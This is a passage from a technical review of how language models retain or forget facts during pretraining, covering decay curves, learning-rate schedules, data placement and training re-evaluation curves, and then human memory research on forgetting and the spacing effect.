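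A much larger experiment gives stronger evidence for varied wording, although it measures a different outcome. In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer search queries by generating a code for the right web page. They gave each of 3.8 million pages 16 training examples, which were either two queries repeated eight times each or 16 different queries. On new queries for the same pages, a 600-million-parameter model ranked the right page first 12.0% of the time before this training, 18.6% after training on repeated queries and 30.6% after training on varied ones.

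Most of the advantage came from new queries that resembled a training query. But accuracy also rose from 6.8% to 14.0% on queries that resembled none, so the varied examples did more than cover more of the likely wordings. For a fact such as Verhoeven's birthplace, differently worded sources may therefore help more than copies, even if the log-probability of the answer fades equally fast after both.

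### Batch size

Chang and colleagues also trained the larger model with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. The immediate jumps were larger, presumably because each passage made up more of the batch and had more influence on the gradient, but the gains faded faster at the middle and late checkpoints. At the middle checkpoint, the decay constant for varied wording and combination sentences rose from 0.15 to 0.26. At the early checkpoint, some constants did not change.

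They report that the point of zero retention came dozens of times sooner with the smaller batches. Most of this reduction comes from counting time in tokens, because each step processed only a sixteenth as many. For the middle checkpoint, with identical wording and exact test sentences, the zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Counted in steps, it fell from about 25,000 to 10,800. For the early checkpoint, the same comparison showed a rise from about 24,000 steps to 33,000.

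The corpus determines how many tokens lie between two appearances of a fact, and the batch size determines how many training steps that takes. A fact that appears once every 4.2 billion tokens comes up every 1,000 steps with the large batches and every 16,000 with the small ones. If each step causes roughly the same amount of forgetting, larger batches help the model retain rare facts by putting fewer steps between exposures.

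Xu and colleagues changed the batch size by factors of one half to four and scaled the learning rate in proportion. In their smallest model, 67% to 72% of the gain survived in every run over stretches of training whose per-step learning rates added up to the same total. The number of examples processed did not matter. Chang and colleagues also ran small-batch tests, but kept the original learning rates and restarted the optimizer, which made the first steps unstable and the results harder to interpret.

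### The learnability threshold

If the fitted line is right, a model loses the whole gain from its exposures after about 25,000 steps. If a fact came up every 30,000 steps, the gain from each exposure would be gone before the next. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which gains can still build up the learnability threshold. Under their hypothesis, common facts accumulate log-probability until the model can state them, but facts that recur at intervals longer than the threshold never do, however long training lasts. In the 1.1-million-step run of K2-Horizon, a threshold of 25,000 steps would mean the model could not learn a fact from fewer than about 44 evenly spaced exposures.

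The hypothesis offers a simple explanation for why models do so poorly on long-tail facts, but the experiment did not test it directly. All repeated exposures were 100 steps apart, and observation ended about 1,500 steps after the last one. The zero point at 25,000 steps is therefore an extrapolation to nearly 17 times the observed period, and a small error in the slope would move it a long way. The same line would reach zero at about 50,000 steps if its decay constant after step 1,500 were 0.20 instead of 0.25. The fitted zero points for the larger model range from about 17,000 to 270,000 steps, depending on the checkpoint, wording and test. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ from these estimates and vary between facts.

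The extrapolation also assumes that forgetting follows the same line until the gain is gone. Over longer periods, Banaei and colleagues found that documents seen once kept 19% of their measured peak gain after 12,000 to 16,000 steps, whereas the fitted line would give about 6%. The comparison is loose because the learning rate in their run was falling to zero, which slows forgetting. Their first measurement also came about 500 steps after the exposure on average, so they probably missed the true peak and overestimated the share kept. Still, there is no sign of a point where the gain disappears entirely.

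### A simple model of reinforcement and decay

Rare facts can remain unlearned without any such cut-off. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, describe a model in which every fact has a strength w between 0 (unknown) and 1 (fully learned). At each training step, the strength changes in two ways. If the batch contains the fact, w first moves a fraction η of the remaining distance towards 1. Then w shrinks by a fraction d, whether or not the fact appeared:

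new w = (1 − d)[w + ηx(1 − w)]

Here x is 1 if the step is an exposure and 0 otherwise. The parameter η, which Gao and colleagues call a learning rate, describes the effect of one exposure on one fact, not the learning rate of a real optimizer.

Suppose exposures occur at random, with probability p at each step. Replacing x by its average, p, gives the average strength from one step to the next:

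new average = (1 − d)[average + ηp(1 − average)]

The average stops changing when the new value equals the old one. Writing w* for that value and multiplying out the right-hand side gives

w* = (1 − d)(1 − ηp)w* + (1 − d)ηp

Collecting the terms in w* on the left leaves w*[d + (1 − d)ηp] = (1 − d)ηp, and therefore

w* = (1 − d)ηp ÷ [d + (1 − d)ηp]

The numerator is the average reinforcement per step for an unknown fact, and the denominator adds the loss per step. With η = 0.2 and d = 0.001, chosen only for illustration, the strength settles at these levels:

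| Average interval between exposures | Long-run average strength |
|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.91 |
| 200 steps | 0.50 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.09 |

A fact seen every 2,000 steps keeps some strength on average, and one seen every 200,000 steps would also keep some, but far less. Starting from zero, all three averages come within 1% of their final values in about 5,000 steps. After that, the gain from each exposure only offsets the losses since the previous one, so even a million more steps wouldn't raise the averages.

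The model also has a threshold, but a milder one. If a correct answer requires a strength of at least 0.5, a fact needs an exposure at least every 200 steps on average. If it requires 0.8, the fact needs one at least every 50 steps. Facts that appear less often stay unanswerable on average, as under Chang and colleagues' hypothesis, but they leave a trace that a sensitive measure such as log-probability could detect. Strength also varies around its average. With regular exposures every 2,000 steps, it would swing between about 0.22 just after an exposure and 0.03 just before the next, so what the finished language model retains would depend partly on when training stopped.

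In this picture, changing how often a fact appears can control how well a model retains it. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tried something similar while training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters for 100,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to a set of invented facts and adjusted how often they would appear. This kept the probability close to a planned path, and the finished model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. The result shows that adjusting frequency can steer a model's knowledge during a full training run, but it doesn't confirm the equilibrium formula, because the algorithm kept changing the frequency.

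### Where the simple model fails

The most obvious mismatch is the shape of forgetting. Without further exposures, strength in the model shrinks by the same fraction at every step. With d = 0.001, its retention after 1,000 steps is close to that of Chang and colleagues' fitted line, but the curves differ before and after:

| Steps since the last peak | Fitted line, middle checkpoint | Simple model, d = 0.001 |
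|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 99% |
| 100 | 60% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% (extrapolated) | 0.005% |

A real network loses much of a new gain within a hundred steps, then keeps the rest for longer than the model predicts. No single value of d can reproduce both the fast early loss and the slower later one. The model therefore probably underestimates how much of the gain remains when exposures are very far apart.

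It also predicts diminishing returns that don't always appear. With η = 0.2, the first exposure takes an unknown fact a fifth of the way to full strength, so further exposures can't bring the total gain above five times the first. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers up to 32 times and found that the gain in log-probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 31 times the gain from a single copy. A much smaller η would fit this result, since a fact would still be far from full strength after 32 exposures. But with η = 0.001, a fact seen every 200 steps would settle at a strength of 0.005 instead of 0.50. Strength and log-probability aren't the same quantity, so neither value of η is a measurement of a real language model.

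Gao and colleagues tested their formula on a small neural network that learned 512 invented associations. They controlled d through weight decay, a training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The general pattern held. At one intermediate setting, sampling a set of rare associations about 3.4 times as often raised the share that the network retained from 1% to 82%. But the size of the effect of d did not match the formula, which implies that, for small d, doubling d doubles the frequency needed for retention. In the network, the required frequency rose roughly with the cube of d, so doubling d increased it about eightfold. The ratio of reinforcement to decay, which should determine retention according to the formula, predicted the results less accurately than decay alone.

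Xu and colleagues trained models without weight decay, and the models still forgot, because later updates interfered with what earlier ones had stored. The amount of interference depends on the content of the later updates, so a large network doesn't forget at a steady rate. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) analyses a simplified network mathematically and shows that it forgets more of a memorized example as training continues, and more still when later examples activate neurons similar to those the example activated. By that reasoning, text about other Dutch botanists might make a model forget more about Verhoeven than the same amount of computer code would.

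How well a model retains a fact can also depend on how later facts are taught. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one of 24 facts and then ten others. Afterwards, it answered 8% to 9% of questions about the earlier fact correctly if the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% if they came as varied examples, so a single decay rate can't describe both cases. The wording used to teach the earlier fact made little difference. These models learned one fact at a time, which is very unlike pretraining on mixed text.

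Gottesman and colleagues tracked real facts through training and found that frequency alone did not determine which ones a model learned or forgot. Recall can also fall even when a fact's frequency stays constant. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, factual recall peaked within a few epochs and then collapsed, rather than rising to a plateau as the simple model would predict.

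Limited capacity could also explain why a model might never learn rare facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found a minimum frequency below which models learned almost nothing from them. In this account, a model that can't store everything reduces its average loss most by storing material that appears more often, so it can fail to learn a rare fact even if it forgets nothing between exposures. The minimum frequency fell as models grew, following a power law. This result is also consistent with the forgetting account, because the larger model in Chang and colleagues' experiment gained more from each exposure, which would lower the frequency it needs.

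## Early and late exposures, and the role of the learning rate

The simple model of reinforcement and decay treats early and late exposures alike. In a real run the learning rate usually falls, which weakens both reinforcement and decay. A sentence about Verhoeven therefore changes the weights less near the end of the run than near the start, but most of that smaller change lasts. Most of the change from an early exposure fades, because almost the whole run follows it, including all the steps with a high learning rate, and each of those steps can overwrite part of what the model has learned. The learning-rate schedule largely determines which exposure leaves more in the finished model.

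### An identical run as the control

Banaei and colleagues measured both effects in an October 2026 experiment on OLMo 2 1B. The experiment covered the model's official mid-training stage, which has 23,852 steps and 50 billion tokens. During this stage, the learning rate falls linearly from about 0.000074 to zero.

Banaei and colleagues started from the same checkpoint as the official run published by the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced only about 0.2% of that run's sequences and kept the rest in the same order, so the official run could serve as the control.

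The researchers flipped a coin to choose which document of each matched pair went into the training text, and they spread the insertions over almost the whole stage. They measured each document's gain relative to the official run, then calculated the effect of an exposure by subtracting the held-out document's gain from the included document's. The main results cover 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. A search of the model's earlier training data had found no long overlaps with any of these documents.

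An average gain of 0.022 per token remained at the end of the stage, making each token about 2% more probable. The standard deviation across pairs was 0.031, larger than the average, so it is hard to tell from one document whether the model trained on it. A test that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents catches only 3.8% of the seen ones. But 13 matched pairs are enough to detect the average effect 80% of the time.

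### Forgetting that the final checkpoint hides

The final model retained about as much from documents it saw early in the stage as from documents it saw late. Over the first 90% of the run, the gain remaining at the end was only 0.00036 higher for every 1,000 steps later that the exposure came. Someone who tested only the finished model could easily conclude that it had forgotten nothing over tens of billions of tokens.

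Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 intermediate checkpoints in both runs. The difference between the models' scores on a document stayed at zero until the document appeared in training, then jumped, and then shrank. Both models trained on identical text after the exposure, so the difference must have shrunk because the exposed model lost some of what the exposure had added.

| Time of exposure | Peak gain per token | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end |
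|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The earliest documents gained almost four times as much as the latest documents but lost nearly four-fifths of it, so they ended with almost exactly the same gain as the latest. With all documents pooled by time since exposure, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

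All these shares are upper bounds, because the first reading came about 500 steps late on average. The delay may also explain why the peaks differ less than the learning rates do. The learning rate averaged about 11 times as high in the first 4,000 steps as after step 20,000, but early gains also faded fastest, so a larger share of them was lost before the first reading.

The cancellation is imperfect and depends on this particular schedule. The small upward trend over the first 90% of the run adds up to about 0.008, a third of the average gain, yet the documents seen after step 20,000 ended no higher than the earliest ones. The best-retained documents were therefore probably those seen late in the stage, but before the learning rate fell close to zero at the very end.

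### More copies and post-training

In the same experiment, the gain from repeated papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.159 per token for eight copies and 0.726 for 32. With 32 copies, each token was about twice as probable as without them. The estimates for repeated papers are rougher because they come from about 100 pairs for most copy counts and 40 for the highest.

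Much of this gain may come from learning the text of the papers rather than the facts in them. For 271 pairs, the inserted version of a paper came from its LaTeX source. When the researchers scored the same papers as text extracted from PDF files, the gain was only 35% as large (95% confidence interval 10% to 53%). The content was the same, so most of the gain seems tied to the form in which the model saw the paper. A drop in a document's log-probability therefore doesn't directly measure the loss of a fact such as a birthplace.

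Post-training removed little of the average gain. Banaei and colleagues post-trained both models with the official recipe, again on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, reduced the gain to 70% of its value after mid-training. The gain then rose to 90% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and was 89% after reinforcement learning. But across pairs, the gain after mid-training correlated at only 0.32 with the gain after the full recipe, so a document with a strong trace before post-training often had a weak one afterwards.

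The experiment covers one small model and the last 50 billion of its roughly 4 trillion training tokens. Retention could be quite different for facts seen during the main phase of pretraining, when the learning rate is higher and far more text follows.

### The same texts at different times

Hubble covers the main phase of pretraining, though with shorter runs. Wei and colleagues trained six models of 1 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of all six, with up to 256 copies of each. Two models saw these insertions only in one half of the run, and the other four only in one quarter.

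When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of the run, the model memorized them but had forgotten them by the end, as intermediate checkpoints show. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than a model that saw the same copies throughout the run. Packing the copies into one quarter also puts them closer together. This could affect the comparison with the spread-out version, but it can't explain the difference between the first and last quarters, since both were equally packed.

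To protect privacy, Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text early in training and diluting it in a larger corpus. Their 8-billion-parameter models memorized the same set of inserted texts less well in a run of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The longer run has more training both between the copies and after most of them, so comparing the two runs can't separate the effect of spacing from that of later forgetting.

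Texts seen early in training were retained much less well in Hubble than in the OLMo 2 experiment, where early and late texts were retained equally well by the end. The OLMo 2 stage was half as long and began with a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The first quarter of Hubble's training includes the period when the model was still learning basic language and may have been poorly able to store facts.

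Gao and colleagues tested timing under tighter control in their small network of 512 invented associations. Every run had the same 600 steps and exactly the same 153,600 training examples, about a third of them extra repetitions of a chosen group of associations. Only the position of these repetitions changed. They came early, late or evenly spread, and the learning rate stayed constant. With weight decay shrinking the weights by 1.2% per step, the network gave the right answer these average probabilities at the end:

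| Extra repetitions | Chosen associations | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 42% | 51% |
| Evenly spread | 64% | 44% |
| Late | 72% | 14% |

Late repetition helped the chosen associations but hurt the others. Under the late schedule, almost all the chosen associations reached a probability of at least 50%, and none of the others did. With early repetition, 23% of the chosen associations and 47% of the others reached that level. A developer who repeats important facts at the end of training should therefore also check what happens to everything else.

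Without weight decay, the late schedule beat the early one by less than two percentage points, so most of the timing effect in this network depends on weight decay, which was very strong. At 1.2% per step, decay alone would reduce a weight to less than a thousandth of its size in 600 steps. In the OLMo 2 mid-training stage, decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 9% over all 23,852 steps. That is far too little to explain why the earliest documents lost four-fifths of their gain, so later gradient updates must have overwritten most of what was lost.

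### Adding up the learning rate after an exposure

The number of steps after an exposure is a poor measure of this overwriting, because a step at a hundredth of the peak learning rate hardly moves the weights. Xu and colleagues instead add up the learning rates of all the steps that follow. For an exposure at step t of a run with T steps, the cumulative learning rate is

Λ = η(t+1) + η(t+2) + … + η(T)

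where η(s) is the learning rate at step s. On a plot of the schedule, Λ is the area under the curve to the right of the exposure. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, this area is a triangle, so an exposure halfway through has half of the steps still to come but only a quarter of the total cumulative learning rate. In the OLMo 2 mid-training stage, Λ would be about 0.75 after an exposure at step 2,000, 0.22 at step 12,000 and 0.005 at step 22,000.

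Xu and colleagues found that forgetting followed Λ closely in their web-search models. In the first round of training, the right page typically stayed among the model's top ten answers to a query as long as Λ was below about 0.29. The model had half forgotten these query-page pairs at 0.42, or 4,200 steps at the peak learning rate of 0.0001, and had forgotten them at about 0.56. In a later round, the model trained for 5,900 more steps after seeing some pairs, mostly at low rates, and retained them as well as pairs it saw much nearer the end.

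The same measure would explain why Chang and colleagues saw slower forgetting at their latest checkpoint, and why the difference vanished once all checkpoints trained at the same learning rate. The numerical limits probably don't carry over to other models. OLMo 2 kept up to 21% of the gain from its earliest documents, though by the figures for web search it should have forgotten them completely. Some gain in log-probability can remain long after the right answer has dropped out of the top ten.

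A small Λ doesn't help if the model learned almost nothing from the exposure. Xu and colleagues separated the two effects by training two versions of the model on the same examples in the same order, but with different learning rate schedules. They looked at pairs that each version had seen once, early in the final phase of training. The learning rate still to come was almost the same (Λ of 0.45 and 0.44), but one version had seen the pairs at 79% of the peak rate and the other at 35%. Accuracy on these pairs in a month of search traffic rose by 6.2 percentage points in the first version and 0.3 in the second. The model learned almost nothing from exposures at a fifth of the peak rate or less.

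Xu and colleagues therefore recommend showing the most important material late in training, but while the learning rate is still at least a quarter of its peak. The benefit of the late phase is less certain. In one round, the model ranked the right page first for 45.3% of pairs seen during the final decline in the learning rate, compared with 30.0% of those seen earlier. When the researchers sampled pairs by how often users clicked on them, the gap shrank to 1.8 points, within the margin of error. In the next round, where the decline took up about three-quarters of the training, they found no gap. They trained each version only once, on search queries instead of ordinary text.

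### Training re-evaluation curves

A developer can also look for the best position by going back over the training data with the finished model. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, computed a model's loss on each of its training batches, in the order in which it had seen them:

re-evaluation loss at step t = loss of the final model on the batch from step t

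An ordinary training curve records the loss on each batch when the model first sees it. The re-evaluation curve records the final model's loss on each of those batches. If the batches come in random order from one source, they are equally difficult on average, so a dip in the re-evaluation curve shows that the final model retains data from that part of the run better than the rest.

Bergsma and colleagues expected valuable data to help most when placed at the lowest point of the curve. To test this, they trained models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a blend rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they divided the run into ten equal segments and trained ten models, each with the code-rich blend in a different segment. Under every schedule, the model that best predicted held-out code-rich text was the one trained on the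 blend in the segment where the curve was lowest.

One of the schedules cuts the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the run. The re-evaluation curve rises after the cut, and the best place for the best data was just before it, although the quick drop in ordinary training loss after the cut makes the last 30% look better. With a learning rate that falls steadily to zero, the curve also turns up slightly at the end. This agrees with the OLMo 2 figures, in which documents from the last steps seem to have had less lasting effect than those from somewhat earlier.

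The curve would be of little practical use if developers had to train a model once to find it and then again to exploit it. Bergsma and colleagues therefore worked out how to predict its shape. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, applies weight decay at every step, so the final weights are a weighted sum of all the updates made during training. The update at step i enters this sum with the coefficient

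c(i) = η(i)λ × (1 − η(i+1)λ) × (1 − η(i+2)λ) × … × (1 − η(T)λ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The first factor is the size of the update when it was made. The others give the share that remains after the weight decay of each later step.

For a learning rate that falls in a straight line from η to zero, a good approximation gives the best position directly. Let u be the fraction of the run still to come, so that the rate at that point is ηu. The sum of the later rates is ηTu² ÷ 2, and the coefficient is roughly proportional to

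u × exp(−u² ÷ 2τ), with τ = 1 ÷ (ηλT)

The first factor is larger for early updates and the second is larger for late ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives a maximum at u = √τ. If τ is 0.1, updates made with 32% of the run remaining contribute most to the final weights.

This calculation includes weight decay but leaves out interference. An update can remain in the weights and still stop helping, because the rest of the network has changed around it. Bergsma and colleagues account for this with a second term that reduces the influence of early batches. With s for the fraction of the run already completed, their predicted curve is

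predicted curve = 1 − c(s)^p × s^m

They fixed p at 0.5 and estimated m from small models. Setting m to 1, only for illustration, moves the best position in the example from 68% to about 79% of the way through the run. A formula for m fitted on models with 111 million parameters predicted the shape of the curves for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters, with a correlation of about 0.98. The formula predicts only the shape, so it shows where in a run the model retains most but not how much it retains.

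Bergsma and colleagues used their method to reinterpret a result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Training on school mathematics problems at the end of the run had improved the 8-billion-parameter model's performance on a test of such problems, but not the 405-billion-parameter model's. The larger model's last phase consisted of 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three steps, with the learning rate falling from 0.0000008 to zero. Such tiny updates could hardly have taught the model anything. The larger model may also have had less left to learn from these problems, and the published result is consistent with both explanations.

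They also ran a small test of their own on a model with 3.9 billion parameters that had finished training on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on another 18 billion tokens, including a block of 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics. At each of three learning rates, the model did slightly better on held-out mathematical text when the block came in the middle than when it came at the end. At the highest rate, even the better placement left the model worse than before the extra training.

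These results favour placing a limited supply of valuable text late in the run, but before the learning rate gets close to zero. Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different kind of model and optimizer setting. Neither group tested whether this placement makes a model better at answering questions about rare facts. The re-evaluation curves measure average prediction error, and the few tokens that spell out a rare fact contribute almost nothing to it.

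### Learning to store facts

The timing effects described so far come from the learning rate and from later overwriting. A model might also be better able to learn facts at some points in training than at others.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a long early period of training in which a model learns almost no individual facts. The models had about 44 million parameters and were trained on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. Each person's test sentences used wording that the model had never seen for that person, so it could not simply repeat a memorized sentence.

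The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Performance then stayed flat for many steps, at the level of a model that knows these frequencies but nothing about any particular person. The models started to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The plateau also appeared in larger and smaller models and with other learning rates.

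Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to attention, the part of the network that lets a model use earlier words to predict the next one. To complete "Ada Verhoeven was born in", the model has to draw on the name. Until it does, getting "Deventer" wrong only weakly corrects the part of the network that stores information about Verhoeven. The researchers tested this by training new models with attention patterns copied from another model. The plateau disappeared when the patterns came from after the other model's own plateau. Patterns from roughly its first thousand steps made learning slower than untrained patterns did, probably because the other model was then attending to words such as "born" rather than the name.

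The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model could learn from the frequent people how to connect names with attributes and then apply the same method to everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the r-th most common person proportional to 1 ÷ r^α. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, which is less skewed than Zipf's law (α = 1). Too much skew made the models overfit to the most frequent people.

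Once the plateau is over, an even distribution becomes better than a skewed one, because with skewed data the rare people appear too seldom. The best results came from starting with a small group of people and later training on everyone equally. The early repetition taught the model how to store facts, even though it meant seeing fewer of them.

If ordinary pretraining has a similar plateau, facts that appear only in the first steps of training are probably lost, which might account for some of the forgetting in Hubble. The plateau is unlikely to matter for most of a long run. Chang and colleagues started from a checkpoint at 170 billion tokens, and by then OLMo could already learn invented facts from single exposures. Natural text also contains many kinds of facts, so a model may pass through several smaller plateaus at different times.

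### Whether late checkpoints learn worse

Findings differ on how a model's ability to learn changes after the plateau. Chang and colleagues found no change in effectivity, the immediate gain from an exposure, once they equalized the learning rate. Kim and colleagues found that later checkpoints learned less. Zucchet and colleagues regularly changed the group of invented people in the training data and found that new groups became easier to learn as training went on.

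Kim and colleagues measured the concentration of activity, which they blame for this decline, as knowledge entropy. They treat part of each layer as a set of memory units that contribute to the output in varying amounts. For each layer they averaged the activity of every unit over 2,000 training texts, converted these averages into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and computed

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

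Knowledge entropy is the sum of the entropies of all the layers. With natural logarithms, a layer that uses 1,000 units equally would have an entropy of 6.9, and a layer that uses only 100 of them equally would have an entropy of 4.6. Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the drop was largest in the last layer.

Kim and colleagues' results would be consistent with Chang and colleagues' if late checkpoints gained as much from each exposure as early ones but lost it sooner, since Kim and colleagues measured only what was left after training. However, Chang and colleagues also found that checkpoints trained at the same learning rate forgot at similar rates. Their training continued on OLMo's ordinary data, so late checkpoints might still forget faster when the data change abruptly, as happened when Kim and colleagues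 switched to biomedical abstracts.

The learning rate is another likely reason. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues' main rate of 0.0004 is about 1.4 times the rate at which Chang and colleagues resumed their early checkpoint, but four times the rate for their late one. Late checkpoints therefore had a larger increase in learning rate. Such an increase can temporarily reduce accuracy. When Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate again at the start of new training rounds, accuracy fell by 4.6 percentage points in one round and 3.6 in another before it recovered.

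The way Kim and colleagues calculated learning probably doesn't explain this result. They measured improvement relative to the starting log-probability, which is usually closer to zero at later checkpoints. The same absolute gain would therefore count as a larger relative improvement, which should have favoured those checkpoints.

Making little-used units more active helped the final checkpoint learn, which a higher learning rate can't explain either. This result suggests that concentrating activity in fewer units does some harm. But the altered model still learned less than an earlier checkpoint with the same entropy, so concentration can be only part of the cause.

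Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite, but their models saw the same six attributes in every new group, so they could get better at that one task with practice. A model that moves from web pages to biomedical abstracts has much less opportunity to do so. The closest match to pretraining that continues on similar text is Chang and colleagues' comparison at a constant learning rate, which showed no clear decline between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. But they tracked each fact for only about 1,500 steps after its last exposure, so they could have missed a difference in what lasts until the end of a full run.

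## Spacing and interference in human memory

Since the late nineteenth century, psychologists have studied how repetition and timing affect human memory, and some have tested the same people over several years. People usually remember more when repetitions are spread out, and the best spacing depends on how long the memory has to last. Time explains only part of forgetting. Learning other things also interferes with memories, and people can fail to recall things they still have in memory.

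### The forgetting curve

For *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus experimented only on himself. He learned series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each series twice without error, then relearned them after an interval of between 20 minutes and 31 days. He completed 163 of these double tests, most with eight series each.

Ebbinghaus measured retention by savings, the share of the original work that he was spared the second time:

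savings = (work to learn − work to relearn) ÷ work to learn

In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) give the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later, a saving of 20%. Savings can reveal a memory too weak to produce a correct answer, as log-probability can in a language model.

Ebbinghaus saved 58% of the work after 19 minutes, about a third after a day, a quarter after six days and a fifth after a month. He summarized the results in a formula, with t as the time in minutes:

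savings = 1.84 ÷ [(log₁₀ t)^1.25 + 1.84]

Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve falls steeply and then flattens, never reaching zero. Extended to a year, it would give a 17% saving in relearning time. Ebbinghaus expected the effect of a first learning to vanish only after an indefinitely long time. The straight line that Chang and colleagues fitted to forgetting in OLMo does reach zero.

Murre and Dros repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros as the only participant. He spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, and they obtained a similar forgetting curve. They concluded that the curve probably jumps upwards at 24 hours, which some researchers attribute to sleep. Ebbinghaus had noticed that he seemed to forget very little between nine and 24 hours, but he thought sleep could not explain it and suspected a chance error.

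Other researchers assume that the probability of recall falls exponentially, by the same fraction in every equal period. *Unbounded Human Learning* (Reddy, Labutov and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption on 859,591 reviews by users of a flashcard program. Including the time since the last review improved predictions, but the exponential models predicted recall only about as well as a model that ignored time and used just the learner's ability and the card's difficulty. The comparison included no power-law curve, so it provides little evidence about the exact shape of forgetting.

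### Gaps, delays and total spans

Ebbinghaus also provided early evidence that spacing repetitions improves retention. After repeating a 12-syllable series 68 times in immediate succession, he needed 7 more repetitions the next day to recite it. In another experiment, he spread 38 repetitions over three days and needed about 6 more on the fourth. The spaced schedule gave about the same result with 44% fewer repetitions.

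In both cases, one day passed between the last practice and the test. This matters because an experiment with two study sessions involves three intervals:

- the gap between the two sessions
- the delay from the second session to the test
- the total span from the first session to the test, which equals the gap plus the delay.

Suppose students take a test 30 days after first studying a list of words. Those who study it again after one day wait 29 days for the test, while those who study it again after 20 days wait only ten. The second group may do better simply because it saw the words more recently. Good experiments therefore give both groups the same delay between the last study session and the test. The group with the longer gap between sessions then has a longer wait from its first session to the test, which should, if anything, put it at a disadvantage.

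A fair comparison of gaps also requires the same amount of practice at each gap. In a study by Bahrick and colleagues (1993), four people learned foreign vocabulary in sessions up to 56 days apart. Five years after the last session, they recalled 60% of the words they had studied at 56-day gaps and 36% of those at 14-day gaps. But every session continued until they knew all the words, and because they forgot more over longer gaps, they also got more practice on the words studied at those gaps.

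*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined 317 experiments. It counted study as massed only if an item stayed in view continuously or disappeared for less than a second. With study time equal, people recalled 37% of massed items and 47% of spaced ones on average. Spacing had no effect or reduced recall in only 12 of 271 comparisons. Spaced study produced better recall even on tests less than a minute later.

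Longer gaps helped only up to a point, and the best gap was longer when the test was further away. Gaps of less than a minute were best for tests within a minute, and gaps of at least a month were best for tests after six months or more. But the evidence on long delays was limited, as only 4% of the comparisons between different gaps involved a delay of over a month.

### The best gap for a year

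*Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008) supplied much of this missing evidence with an online experiment on 1,354 people. Each participant learned 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway), until they had answered every question correctly once. After a gap of three minutes to 105 days, they went through all the questions twice more, seeing the right answer each time. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days later. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 26 combinations of gap and delay, and excluded facts that a person already knew.

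At every delay, recall rose as the gap grew and then declined:

| Delay before the test | Estimated best gap | Best gap as a share of the delay | Relative gain in recall over the three-minute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The best gap grew with the delay, but much more slowly. These estimates come from curves drawn through the tested gaps, while the gains refer to the best gap tested. The 27-day estimate is approximate because the nearest tested gaps were 21 and 35 days, with 25 and 41 participants respectively. Recall rose steeply up to the best gap and fell gently after it, so a gap that was too short reduced recall much more than one that was too long.

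Cepeda and colleagues described the results with a formula in which the gap has two effects. With g for the gap and t for the delay, both in days:

recall = A × (0.011t + 1)^(−R)

A = 0.76 + 0.24e^(−0.017g)

R = 1 + 0.092 × [ln(g + 1) − 3.453]²

A is recall immediately after the second session, and it falls as the gap grows. R is the rate of forgetting afterwards, and it is lowest at a gap of about 31 days. For a test after a week, the formula gives 88% recall with a one-day gap and 86% with a 21-day gap. For a test after 350 days, it gives 7% with the one-day gap and 19% with the 21-day gap. A schedule can therefore produce better recall soon after study but worse recall a year later. The formula is only a convenient summary, and other functions fit the data about as well.

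### Why spacing helps

The most intuitive explanation of the spacing effect is deficient processing, the theory that people pay less attention to something they have just seen, so the second of two massed repetitions adds little. Some evidence supports this theory. In an experiment by Hintzman and colleagues (1973), massing seemed to weaken the memory of the second presentation but not the first.

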